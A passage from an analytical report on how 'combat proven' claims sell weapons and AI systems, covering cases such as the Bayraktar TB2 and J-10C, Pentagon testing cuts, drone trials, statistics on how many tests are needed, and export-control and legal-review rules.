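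Buyers far from any war have sometimes dropped a product or supplier after poor results. Essex Police stopped using its cameras after three false alerts in nine days and a finding of possible bias. In 2018, the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the work did not produce an effective prototype and that the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril.

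A better hypothesis may be that buyers punish failures they can see and have to live with. That would explain the Ukrainian units, whose drones crashed in front of them, and Essex Police, whose officers had to face the people they had wrongly stopped. It would also explain the Patriot crews, who couldn't see their misses. But it's easy to find a rule that fits ten cases after the fact, and these cases aren't a random sample. Most became public because somebody leaked a document or talked to a journalist, and a buyer who quietly declined to renew a contract would not appear among them.

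Germany doesn't fully fit either version. It knew about the HX-2's poor scores in Ukraine before it bought the drone, and seems to have accepted the low reliability.

### The Bayraktar TB2

Combat can also help a seller because the weapon performed well. The best-known recent example is the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone made by the Turkish company Baykar. Turkish forces first used it in 2014, but it became famous in 2020, when it was used in wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used it to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences.

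Exports then spread quickly. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) counted at least 26 states with Turkish drones by December 2023 and seven more awaiting delivery. Baykar said it had exported armed drones to 33 countries. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, videos of TB2s hitting Russian tanks circulated widely. A Turkish industry representative told Crisis Group, "No fancy PR campaign could have had that impact."

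In *TB2 Bayraktar*, Péria-Peigné (2023) also connects the drone's growing list of customers with Azerbaijan's victory, but adds that the Turkish government promotes the sales. International Crisis Group found other reasons to buy. A TB2 cost about $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for the American MQ-9 Reaper. Turkish companies were reportedly more willing than their competitors to share technical knowledge, and some sent staff to train the customer for a year or more. American drones could come with political conditions. Turkey was also using drone sales to repair relations with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

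Ukraine's first order supports the view that the TB2 didn't need combat fame to sell. Ukraine agreed to buy six for $69 million in 2019, before the wars that made the drone famous. But Turkey had already been using the TB2 for five years, so it wasn't untested.

Saudi Arabia's purchases show that sales can be only loosely tied to results. It bought and co-produced the Karayel-SU, a Turkish drone, and a number of these were reportedly shot down in Yemen. That experience may have put it off the Karayel-SU, but in 2023 it still signed a very large deal for other Turkish drones, made by Baykar.

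Buying one of these systems also makes it harder to change suppliers. International Crisis Group notes that some Turkish drones need Turkish munitions, and that customers depend on Turkey for maintenance and software upgrades. Once crews know one model, it's easier to buy the next from the same company. Some of the continued orders in the first table may reflect this dependence and have little to do with speed or reliability.

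### Studies of combat use and sales

*The Effects of the Russia-Ukraine War on Arms Sales* (Alizadeh and Emamifar, 2022) argues that the performance of Turkish and American weapons in Ukraine increased exports. It also cites the French Exocet missile, which sank the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in 1982 and later sold widely. But a case study of two successful exporters can't separate the effect of performance from the effects of price, politics or a general rush to rearm. That would require a comparison with similar weapons that had not been used in war.

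Russia's arms exports fell by 31% between 2013–17 and 2018–22, according to Rumley and Dugit-Gros in *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is Reshaping the Global Arms Market*, although its forces were using their weapons in Syria for most of that time. The invasion of Ukraine can't explain the whole fall, because only the last ten months of the second period came after it. Exports might have fallen further without the combat record from Syria, but that record didn't guarantee growth.

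Financial economists have used event studies to measure how war affects the value of arms companies. An event study estimates the return a share would normally have had, given the market's movement, and subtracts it from the actual return. If the share returns *R* on one day and the market returns *M*, this abnormal return is *R* − (*α* + *βM*), where *α* and *β* are estimated from the share's past behaviour. The total effect of an event is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around it.

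*The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026) applied this method to the world's largest arms companies. They gained an average of 10 percentage points after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but about zero after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The first gain came mainly from European companies, which gained more than 20% on average after a month, according to what appears to be a summary of the same research on the SAFE Finance Blog. The proposed explanation is that policymakers reacted differently to the two wars. If so, investors were responding to the prospect of bigger defence budgets, not to how well any company's weapons had worked.

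*Financial Market Dynamics and International Defense Contractors* (Koval, 2024) applies the same method to events during the war in Ukraine, with a sample that includes Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. The effect of one weapon is hard to detect in the share prices of companies this large. Lockheed had $63 billion of defence revenue in 2022, so even an outstanding combat debut might barely move its shares.

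A fighter aircraft provides a more direct example. In May 2025 Pakistan said that its Chinese-made J-10Cs had shot down five Indian jets, three of them French Rafales. The Japan Times (2025) reported that shares in the J-10C's maker, Avic Chengdu, rose 20.6% in a day, while those of Dassault, which makes the Rafale, fell 6.2%. The evidence for Pakistan's claim was still inconclusive. These are raw one-day price changes for two companies, so other news could account for part of them, but they suggest that investors put a high value on an unconfirmed combat record.

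China offered Indonesia the "battle-tested" J-10C less than a month after the fighting, according to The EurAsian Times. In its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission accuses China of spreading mislabelled photographs of supposedly downed Rafales and passing off video game clips as combat footage. The commission advises the US Congress and is not neutral, but if it's right, this is an extreme case of Spence's problem, since a seller can produce a video game clip just as easily for a bad aircraft as for a good one.

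Indonesia's defence ministry had said it would consider reports of the J-10's use, and in October the government confirmed it was buying 42. It did not give up its Rafales, despite reported lobbying by Chinese embassy officials. But the EurAsian Times writes that Beijing had been unable to finalise a J-10C deal, so Indonesia's announcement may not yet be a firm contract.

None of this research isolates the effect of a combat record on sales. The TB2 and the J-10C make a large effect plausible for some products, but in both cases the weapon was also cheap or politically convenient, or the seller's government was promoting it heavily.

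### Why investors want quick deployment

Venture capital gives some young arms companies a reason to seek that effect early. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) examines venture investment in the American defence market. A venture fund buys stakes in many start-ups and expects most of them to fail or do modestly. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so the few winners have to grow, sometimes to 50 or 100 times the original investment, within about ten years. Schwarz argues that this encourages companies to overpromise and tolerate errors for the sake of growth.

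Investors in a defence start-up usually don't make enough by selling it to an established arms maker. When a software company is sold, its investors might get back 10 or 15 times their money, but in defence they normally get back only one or two times. Defence investors therefore need the company to become big enough for the stock market, which takes large government contracts.

A start-up could also easily need new money before its first big customer has signed. Start-ups typically raise money every 12 to 18 months and have to show progress each time, while most Pentagon contracts used to take 18 to 24 months just to finalise. A long independent test would lengthen the wait, but a few flights at the front can give the company something to show investors within weeks.

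Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, describes a Ukrainian initiative called Darkstar that connects weapons companies with front-line brigades so that start-ups can "battle test" their products. She says this drives up the start-ups' valuations, but doesn't say by how much. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) predicts that these investments will create demand for battlefield testing grounds. The institute is a think tank critical of American military policy, and its prediction, even if correct, would not show that companies cause wars in order to test their products.

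A venture fund can still make a large profit if 94 of its 100 companies disappoint, but the success of the other six doesn't help a platoon that depends on one of the 94. Some officials have still adopted the investors' attitude. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, told an event organised by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", provided it was done within the law and the Constitution.

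Schwarz's account of the incentives is convincing, but she doesn't compare the failure rates of venture-backed and other weapons. The Patriot came from a long-established contractor, and scrutiny still discredited its claimed success rate. Private money can also pay for more testing, and when a start-up's early prototypes crash, investors, not taxpayers, bear much of the cost.

### The case for buying early

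Armies have their own reasons to want speed, regardless of what investors want. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that Western procurement puts too much weight on accuracy and reliability and too little on speed and cost. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Its makers respond to complaints from the front within weeks, whereas Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7%.

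Ruzic concedes that technical reliability suffers under the Russian approach, that secrecy makes failure rates hard to verify, and that ethical oversight is minimal. The 77.7% figure is therefore no better established than the Western companies' figures. An outside count would omit strikes that nobody filmed or published, and an army has less reason to publish its misses than its hits.

Ruzic wants buyers to judge weapons by cost per effect, the cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results. In his example, a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs $30,000. The munition's figure assumes that it always hits. At a hit rate of 25%, the cost rises to $120,000 per target, and at 10% it reaches $300,000, the same as the Reaper. Ruzic's measure therefore reflects reliability, provided that somebody counts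 the failures, but it excludes harm to bystanders.

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument for speed. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a month. It can use a drone now that hits 40% of the time, or wait a year for a better-tested one that hits 80% of the time. After the first year, the early drone has 480 hits and the later one has none. If the early drone never improves, the later one needs another year to catch up. If updates from the front raise the early drone's hit rate to 80% within the first year, the later one never catches up. Soldiers might also die during the year of waiting because they had no drone.

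The same choice also leads to up to 720 failed launches in the first year. If one in 100 of those hurt a soldier or bystander, about seven people would be hurt. Whether the army should accept this depends on what it would otherwise have used, which might have been artillery that did more harm.

A country under attack has a strong case for buying the early drone. The case is weaker for Germany, Taiwan or Poland, which are not at war, so their benefit from buying early depends on how likely a war is before the better version arrives. They might still want an early batch for training, but that would justify a small order more easily than a large one. A police force choosing facial recognition has even less reason to skip a year of tests.

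Fast updates have made some systems more reliable, including the V-BAT and apparently Helsing's older HF-1. Demanding users of both systems reported failures, and the companies acted on those reports. Buyers who hear only about successes can't put the same pressure on a seller.

Supporters of Europe's defence start-ups also warn against punishing failure too quickly. After the Virtus missed its targets in Kenya, a guest contributor to Hitchcock wrote in *The lesson from Haraka Storm* that it is "significantly better to fail in training" than in war. That is true, and it is a reason to test weapons hard before troops depend on them. By December 2025 Germany's top general was reporting much better results for the Virtus, and Germany ordered it two months later. The drone passed further live-fire trials in November 2026, before its first deliveries. If Germany had dropped the company after four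 misses, it might have lost a useful weapon. But the published results leave out the number of shots, so other buyers can't tell how much the drone has improved.

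## Testing and purchasing rules that could correct the incentive

An army that tests a drone itself before ordering thousands doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims about its performance in combat. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests for major programmes. The law that created this role is still in force, but the Director's office has had far fewer staff since 2025.

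### The Pentagon's testing office

In May 2025 Hegseth told the office to drop every function that the law did not require, arguing that the other work made it harder to deploy weapons quickly. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also limited the office to 30 civilian posts. The office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, helped trigger the decision, according to sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025).

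GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter by two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives 126 posts before the cut, while Military Times (2025) reported 82 civilians on the staff. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the cuts will save money. Hegseth estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year, roughly what Germany approved for one of its two drone suppliers.

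The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the office merged some entries. But staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They also worried that the armed services could use a fast purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid operational tests. The staff have an interest in a bigger office, but their concern is supported by the fact that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route by February 2026.

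The office's results show why independent testing matters. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, compares its latest verdicts with those of the previous nine years. Of these verdicts, "suitable" comes closest to measuring reliability, though it also covers safety and training.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its mission | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
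| Suitable for service | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 samples are small. If the true rate of effectiveness were still 53%, four or fewer successes in 11 would occur by chance about one year in five. But even in the earlier years, the testers found about half the systems less than fully suitable.

The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases. In some of the others, troops had received the system before any operational test, or the tested version differed from the one in service. Combat records also often cover a version other than the one in service.

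### Orders to adopt AI faster

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 says that "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A monthly Barrier Removal Board will look for "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It therefore can't waive the testing law for major programmes, but it could presumably waive the Pentagon's own AI testing manual, which requires hidden test data.

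The memo also makes it a primary criterion for future purchases that the military can deploy a supplier's latest models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must report each month on how quickly priority projects deploy. Unless they must also report monthly error figures, a manager can look successful by delivering a poorly tested model on time. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's justification, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some systems, but officials can't know which ones without measuring both risks.

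A presidential memorandum in June 2026 again pressed security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The Pentagon can still attach conditions to its purchases. In October it issued guidance on applying President Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives to AI contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), and it could use the same method to require error rates.

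### Competitive drone trials

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program suggests that buyers can move quickly and still run independent trials. In four rounds called Gauntlets, military operators fly competing attack drones, and companies with higher scores get larger orders. The department intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to testimony by West (2026). A company whose drone flies badly in the trial should get a small order or none, even if its combat record is impressive.

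*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second round, held in Colorado in the summer of 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. That is about 81 flights per model, far more than the 14 or 17 on which the HX-2's published scores are based. The Pentagon then ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, which ranked first for fighting in confined spaces, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which ranked first for long-range strikes, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026).

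The plans for this round included jamming and denial of satellite navigation (DroneXL, 2026). Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, built the defences the drones faced (Mukhina, 2026). The test therefore uses knowledge from the front, but a drone that fails on the range doesn't endanger a unit in combat.

Officials described the progress between rounds less carefully. They said only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round, while all 11 "platforms" flown at long distance in the second had reached 15. The first figure appears to count individual drones, while the second counts models, so a model that reached 15 kilometres in one of ten flights might be counted as having reached that distance.

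The programme also rewards fast delivery. Companies that did well in the first round were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 after more than five months, and thinks a shortage of parts made outside China was the likely cause. Neros finished early and got a bonus order for 2,000 more. Deliveries from three other companies, including the top scorer, Skycutter, were still marked as pending inspection. That could mean faulty parts or slow paperwork. Either way, a few good drones in a trial can't guarantee that the next 2,000 will be equally well made.

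### Britain's rules

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024. They cover a system from planning to withdrawal and require teams to assess ethical risks, test the system and monitor it in service. They reach further than the American production rules, which apply only to major programmes. But the ministry can change the directive without a vote in Parliament, and individual projects largely set their own pass marks.

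The ministry also plans an AI Model Arena for comparing suppliers. If every model is tested on the same hidden data, a supplier can't pick the test that makes its model look best. The comparison could still mislead buyers if the data don't resemble the conditions troops will meet, or if companies learn to tune their models for the arena.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a buyer allows no failures in a test. If a drone works with probability *R* on each flight and the flights are independent, it passes *n* flights in a row with probability *R*ⁿ. For a confidence level *C*, the buyer wants a drone that only just falls short of *R* to pass no more than 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

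*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

| What the buyer wants to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Works at least 80% of the time | 90% | 11 |
| Works at least 90% of the time | 90% | 22 |
| Works at least 99% of the time | 95% | 299 |
| Error rate below 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| Error rate below 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

(The 36 straight hits mentioned in the discussion of the Virtus came from a stricter, two-sided interval.)

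At $50,000 a drone, 22 flights would use up $1.1 million worth of drones, less than half a percent of what Germany approved for each supplier. But a drone that works 95% of the time would fail such a short test about two times in three. A fairer test needs more flights. If the buyer accepts one failure in 38 flights, that drone's chance of passing rises from 32% to 43%, with about the same protection against bad drones.

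Companies also need space to fly drones in realistic conditions, but most commercial firms can't get access to it, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*. The Pentagon's testing office wants more jammers and radio emitters for its ranges because the ranges don't currently reproduce the crowded signals of a modern war.

For rare errors that kill people, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. A computer can run 3,000 correctly labelled images through a vehicle detector in minutes, but no army will carry out 3,000 live strikes near civilians as a test. Even a detector that passed would not be safe everywhere, since an error rate of 1 in 1,000 caused 50 false alarms in the invented city.

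The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003 after an unusual combination of faults, which might never have occurred in thousands of ordinary flights.

Testers therefore need other evidence about rare harm. They can construct difficult cases, trace how each part might fail and study near misses. Simulations can cover more situations, but only after someone has checked them against live results. Engineers can also limit the damage from unforeseen errors, for example by preventing a warhead from arming outside an agreed area.

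### A standard file behind combat claims

Once a weapon has been used in a war, buyers could refuse to accept "combat proven" without a standard file of evidence. The file would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it would record | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hardware and software used, and every change since | HX-2, whose combat results may come from an earlier configuration |
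| Attempts | Every drone the crew tried to use, including those that never took off | Altius, with 2,000 flight hours but no count of failures |
| Conditions | Dates, terrain, weather, jamming and who operated it | Spike Firefly, shown in a 14-second video |
| Failures | Their number and causes, plus cases nobody could resolve | Patriot, whose scorers tended to resolve doubts in favour of a kill |
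| Civilian harm | Investigations, findings and strikes nobody examined | Maven, with 13,000 targets and no published error rate |

Unresolved cases matter because sellers can inflate a hit rate by leaving them out. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones, sees 60 hits and 25 failures, and loses contact with the other 15. A seller who ignores those 15 can advertise a hit rate of 71%. An honest seller would report a range of 60% to 75%, since the 15 could all have missed or all have hit.

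A company with a good record could complete the file more easily than one with a bad record, so a completed file would be a better signal of quality than the "combat proven" label alone. But the seller often doesn't have the data. The army does, and it may want to protect its reputation or an ally's industry. An independent checker would need the original logs as well as the summary. For spyware, even accurate logs would do little to show whether it was misused, because the agency that chose the targets would also define misuse.

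### Staged contracts, retesting and failure reports

Under a staged contract, an army buys a small batch, tests part of it and orders more only if the drones reach a pass mark. Germany's spending caps and the Gauntlets both work partly this way. If officials choose the test drones at random from a delivered batch, the maker can't submit specially built ones.

Small batches cost more per drone, and a start-up may need a large order before it can open a factory. An army with a new brigade to equip may also waive the pass mark, and a seller who expects this has little reason to worry about failing. Publishing the mark in advance would at least make a waiver visible.

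Software updates make testing more expensive. If a developer makes 20 changes a month, repeating a 22-flight test after each one would use up 440 drones a month. A buyer could instead reserve live flights for changes to guidance, target recognition or the warhead, and run automated checks after the rest. That would miss some faults, since a change that looks minor can affect something important.

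The June memorandum bars companies from altering AI models in military use without prior approval, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026). This rule could help because the Pentagon would know about a change in time to test it. But the Pentagon could approve a change without testing it, and a slow approval could delay an urgent repair.

Some faults will appear only in service, so buyers also need reports of failures in the field. The Pentagon's testing office recommends collecting reliability data once systems are in use and wants to build diagnostic tools into software. A drone can automatically log a lost link or a failed motor, but not that an army chose the wrong target.

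To estimate that rate, an army could investigate a random sample of targets. Suppose it had investigated 299 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found no mistakes. It could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the targets were wrong, which could still mean nearly 130 mistakes. Investigating only the strikes that drew complaints would not produce a rate. Crews and companies may also hide failures if admitting one ends a career or a contract, so penalties should fall mainly on concealment.

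### Testing AI agents in command

AI agents make all of these methods harder to apply. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, for example that a system behaves repeatably and keeps the same objectives. They found that AI agents weaken all eight.

An AI agent works in steps, choosing sources, using tools and storing what it learns, and the output of each step becomes the input to the next. If each of 20 steps independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be only 82%. Testers therefore have to check the steps as well as the final answer. Several agents working together can also produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

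Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence can't support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers might show that an agent stays within a defined mission, obeys limits that other software enforces while the agent runs, or varies by a known amount between runs. Some evidence can come only from use, so officials would have to keep deciding whether to leave the system in service. They would also set conditions under which old evidence expires and name someone to deal with the remaining uncertainty.

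This is a review of methods, so it doesn't give a failure rate for Agent Network or any other fielded system. It also leaves open how to test whether people can supervise these agents properly, although the Pentagon's promises depend on that.

### Legal action against false claims

Advertising law already punishes some unsupported claims about AI. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues, had exaggerated how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

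A week later the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The company agreed not to make claims about accuracy or bias unless competent testing supports them. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the claims, but the remedy resembles the evidence file.

Similar laws apply only partly to arms sales. The FTC mainly protects consumers and ordinary businesses, not defence ministries with their own experts. "Combat proven" is also harder to disprove than a stated hit rate, because it may be literally true after a single use. Courts also often treat vague praise as sales talk.

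The False Claims Act is more promising for sales to the US government. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses, and whistleblowers can start a case. But the falsehood has to matter to the payment. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if an agency keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence the falsehood didn't matter. An agency that overlooks poor results may weaken its own case.

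Secrecy can also end a lawsuit. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, accused her former employer TRW of misrepresenting test results for a missile defence sensor. A court dismissed her case after the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

A foreign government would usually have to rely on its own law or its contract. A contract that guarantees a minimum hit rate, with a refund if the system falls short, would probably protect a buyer such as Taiwan more than a right to complain about an American advertisement.

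### Urgency and secrecy

Hegseth defended faster purchasing in a speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if soldiers would otherwise have nothing, but a weapon that fails in combat is also an operational risk, so skipping a test may only move the risk from the Pentagon's budget to the troops.

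Useful tests also needn't take years, since the second Gauntlet produced 1,858 flights within weeks. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles. The department fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. A country under invasion may still have to field a drone before testing it fully, but it can start with a small batch while testing the same version at home.

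Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to public evidence, because a list of failures can show an enemy what to attack. The watchdog group POGO documented that on 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of its testing office's annual reports. The Pentagon described this as an operational security measure. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported that the reason was a fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the reports. That is plausible, since many reports together can reveal patterns that a single report does not.

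But the reports were unclassified, and US law requires an unclassified version. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still on the same website, but the links to them were gone. Removing the links probably hindered ordinary readers more than foreign intelligence services.

Testers with security clearances can examine results that the public can't see, and governments can share those results with allied buyers. A public summary could give the number of attempts and the testers' verdict without identifying the jamming that defeated the weapon. Outsiders would still have to trust the testers, which is a reason to keep the testing office independent and adequately staffed.

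### The Anthropic dispute

Buyers also depend on suppliers to tell them what a product shouldn't be used for. Defense One (2026) reported that the January AI strategy requires "any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services. That wording conflicts with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company refused to drop those limits, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk.

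Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

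The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide on lawful military uses. It also can't depend on a tool that a supplier might restrict during a war. But some usage limits are safety information. A supplier that thinks its model makes too many mistakes to choose targets on its own ought to say so before the sale.

Other suppliers may conclude that objecting to a use is riskier than accepting one they have doubts about. The June memorandum could add to the pressure to accept. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. It also bans unauthorised surveillance of US citizens with advanced AI, which partly addresses one of Anthropic's concerns. Contracts could reduce the pressure by requiring suppliers to report known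 technical limits and protecting those that do, while leaving decisions about lawful use to the government.

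## Export controls, human rights duties and international rules

Most rules in export control and the law of war determine who may receive a product or how an army may use it. Governments did not design them to check sales claims, so a seller who obeys them all can still call a poor weapon "combat proven". A few rules are more relevant to the claim because they affect how a company may test, describe or improve its product.

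### What an export licence covers

An arms exporter usually needs a licence from its own government. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses) to help them decide which products require a licence, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. The lists define products by technical features. A drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight is on the dual-use list if it can stay airborne for an hour, or for half an hour if it can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. The definition does not require the drone to be reliable.

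The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 makes a similar list binding on exporters in every member state, while arms exports come under separate rules. Unlisted surveillance technology also needs a licence if the authorities inform the exporter that the customer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities. But the regulation covers exports from the EU, so a police force in Madrid doesn't need a licence under it to import facial recognition software from Israel.

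The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers missiles, combat aircraft, small arms and several other kinds of conventional weapon, but its categories do not include targeting software sold by itself. A member government may not approve a transfer if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must also assess the risk of other serious violations and refuse the export if that risk is overriding. Israel and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

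None of these three systems requires officials to find out how the maker tested a product or how often it failed. The human rights checks concern what the recipient might do with the product. Suppose an army's unlawful attacks on civilians help a company improve and advertise a drone, which the company then sells to a peaceful country. The sale could pass the treaty's risk assessment because the new owner is unlikely to commit war crimes with the drone.

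### Easier exports from Israel and Ukraine

Israeli exporters normally need a marketing licence before they promote a controlled product abroad and an export licence before they deliver it. The *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026), from the Israeli law firm Shibolet, explains that the marketing requirement can apply even when a salesman shows a customer a dummy with no working parts. The state could therefore check combat claims before foreign buyers hear them. But the Defense Export Control Agency's *Message from Director* describes the agency's job as balancing national security, politics, international commitments and the needs of industry, a list that does not include the accuracy of advertising.

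Israel is cutting back its marketing licence requirements. CTech's *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition intensifies* reports that a parliamentary committee approved the first phase of the ministry's reform, which speeds up registration and marketing approvals. Later phases would exempt more countries, so that most unclassified products would need only one licence. In return, the ministry promises tougher enforcement to keep Israeli technology away from unauthorised users.

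By late November 2026, the ministry had processed about 16,000 marketing applications and 5,900 export applications that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*. At its conference a year earlier, the agency gave almost the same totals, 16,566 and 5,770, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Outlines Strategic Defense Export Priorities at DECA Annual Conference* (2025). Nearly three quarters of these applications are for marketing licences, which helps explain why exporters want to be rid of them. Neither year's figures show how many applications the agency refused.

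Ukraine started from much tighter restrictions. Its export commission issued the first permits to Ukrainian defence companies in February 2026, after eight months without a meeting (Kyiv Post, *Ukrainian Defense Companies Received First Permits for Military Exports*). In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine would open exports through "Drone Deals", agreements with selected countries (Vakulina, 2026, *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with 'Drone Deals'*). According to the Polish research institute OSW, Kyiv wants to choose partners based on their support for Ukraine against Russia (*Exports under special supervision*, 2026).

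A fast-track procedure for these partners followed on 1 July. LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) explains that an application can skip the commission if the product is not on a list of critical weapons and the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and three intelligence and security services all agree. Three months later, the fast track had produced no permits. The export control service told Laichter that it lacked the mechanisms to issue one (*Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*, 2026).

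The Ukrainian procedure is indirectly linked to testing. Its scope includes goods that Ukraine has adopted for service, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports*. Ukraine normally requires tests before it accepts equipment. These tests give a foreign buyer some assurance, although the manufacturer runs them.

The first finished combat drones that Ukraine cleared for export went to an American buyer that had its own test results. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine clears its first-ever export of finished combat drones* reports that the model, the F10, had scored 72.9 out of 100 in the Pentagon's first Gauntlet trial, ranked sixth among 25 vendors and won an order for 2,000 drones. With these results, the Pentagon could compare the F10 with its competitors without relying on the "combat proven" label.

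### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. The requirement applies to states that buy a weapon as well as those that develop it, so Germany has to review the HX-2 regardless of what Ukraine concluded about it. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

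A combat record can't replace this legal review, because the state should complete the review before using the weapon. Data from another army's earlier use of the weapon in combat might help the reviewers, especially if it includes cases where the weapon struck the wrong target. But the reviewers are assessing whether the weapon is lawful rather than how reliable it is, and a drone that usually fails to launch can still be lawful.

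Article 36 does not mention software updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has long advised states to repeat the review when a modification changes what a weapon does. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, contains a more specific test. States should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects they expect it to have. Applied to an imaginary autonomous drone, the test might work like this:

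| Change | New review? |
|---|---|
| Longer-lasting battery | Probably not, unless it greatly extends the area the drone searches |
| New model for recognising vehicles | Yes |
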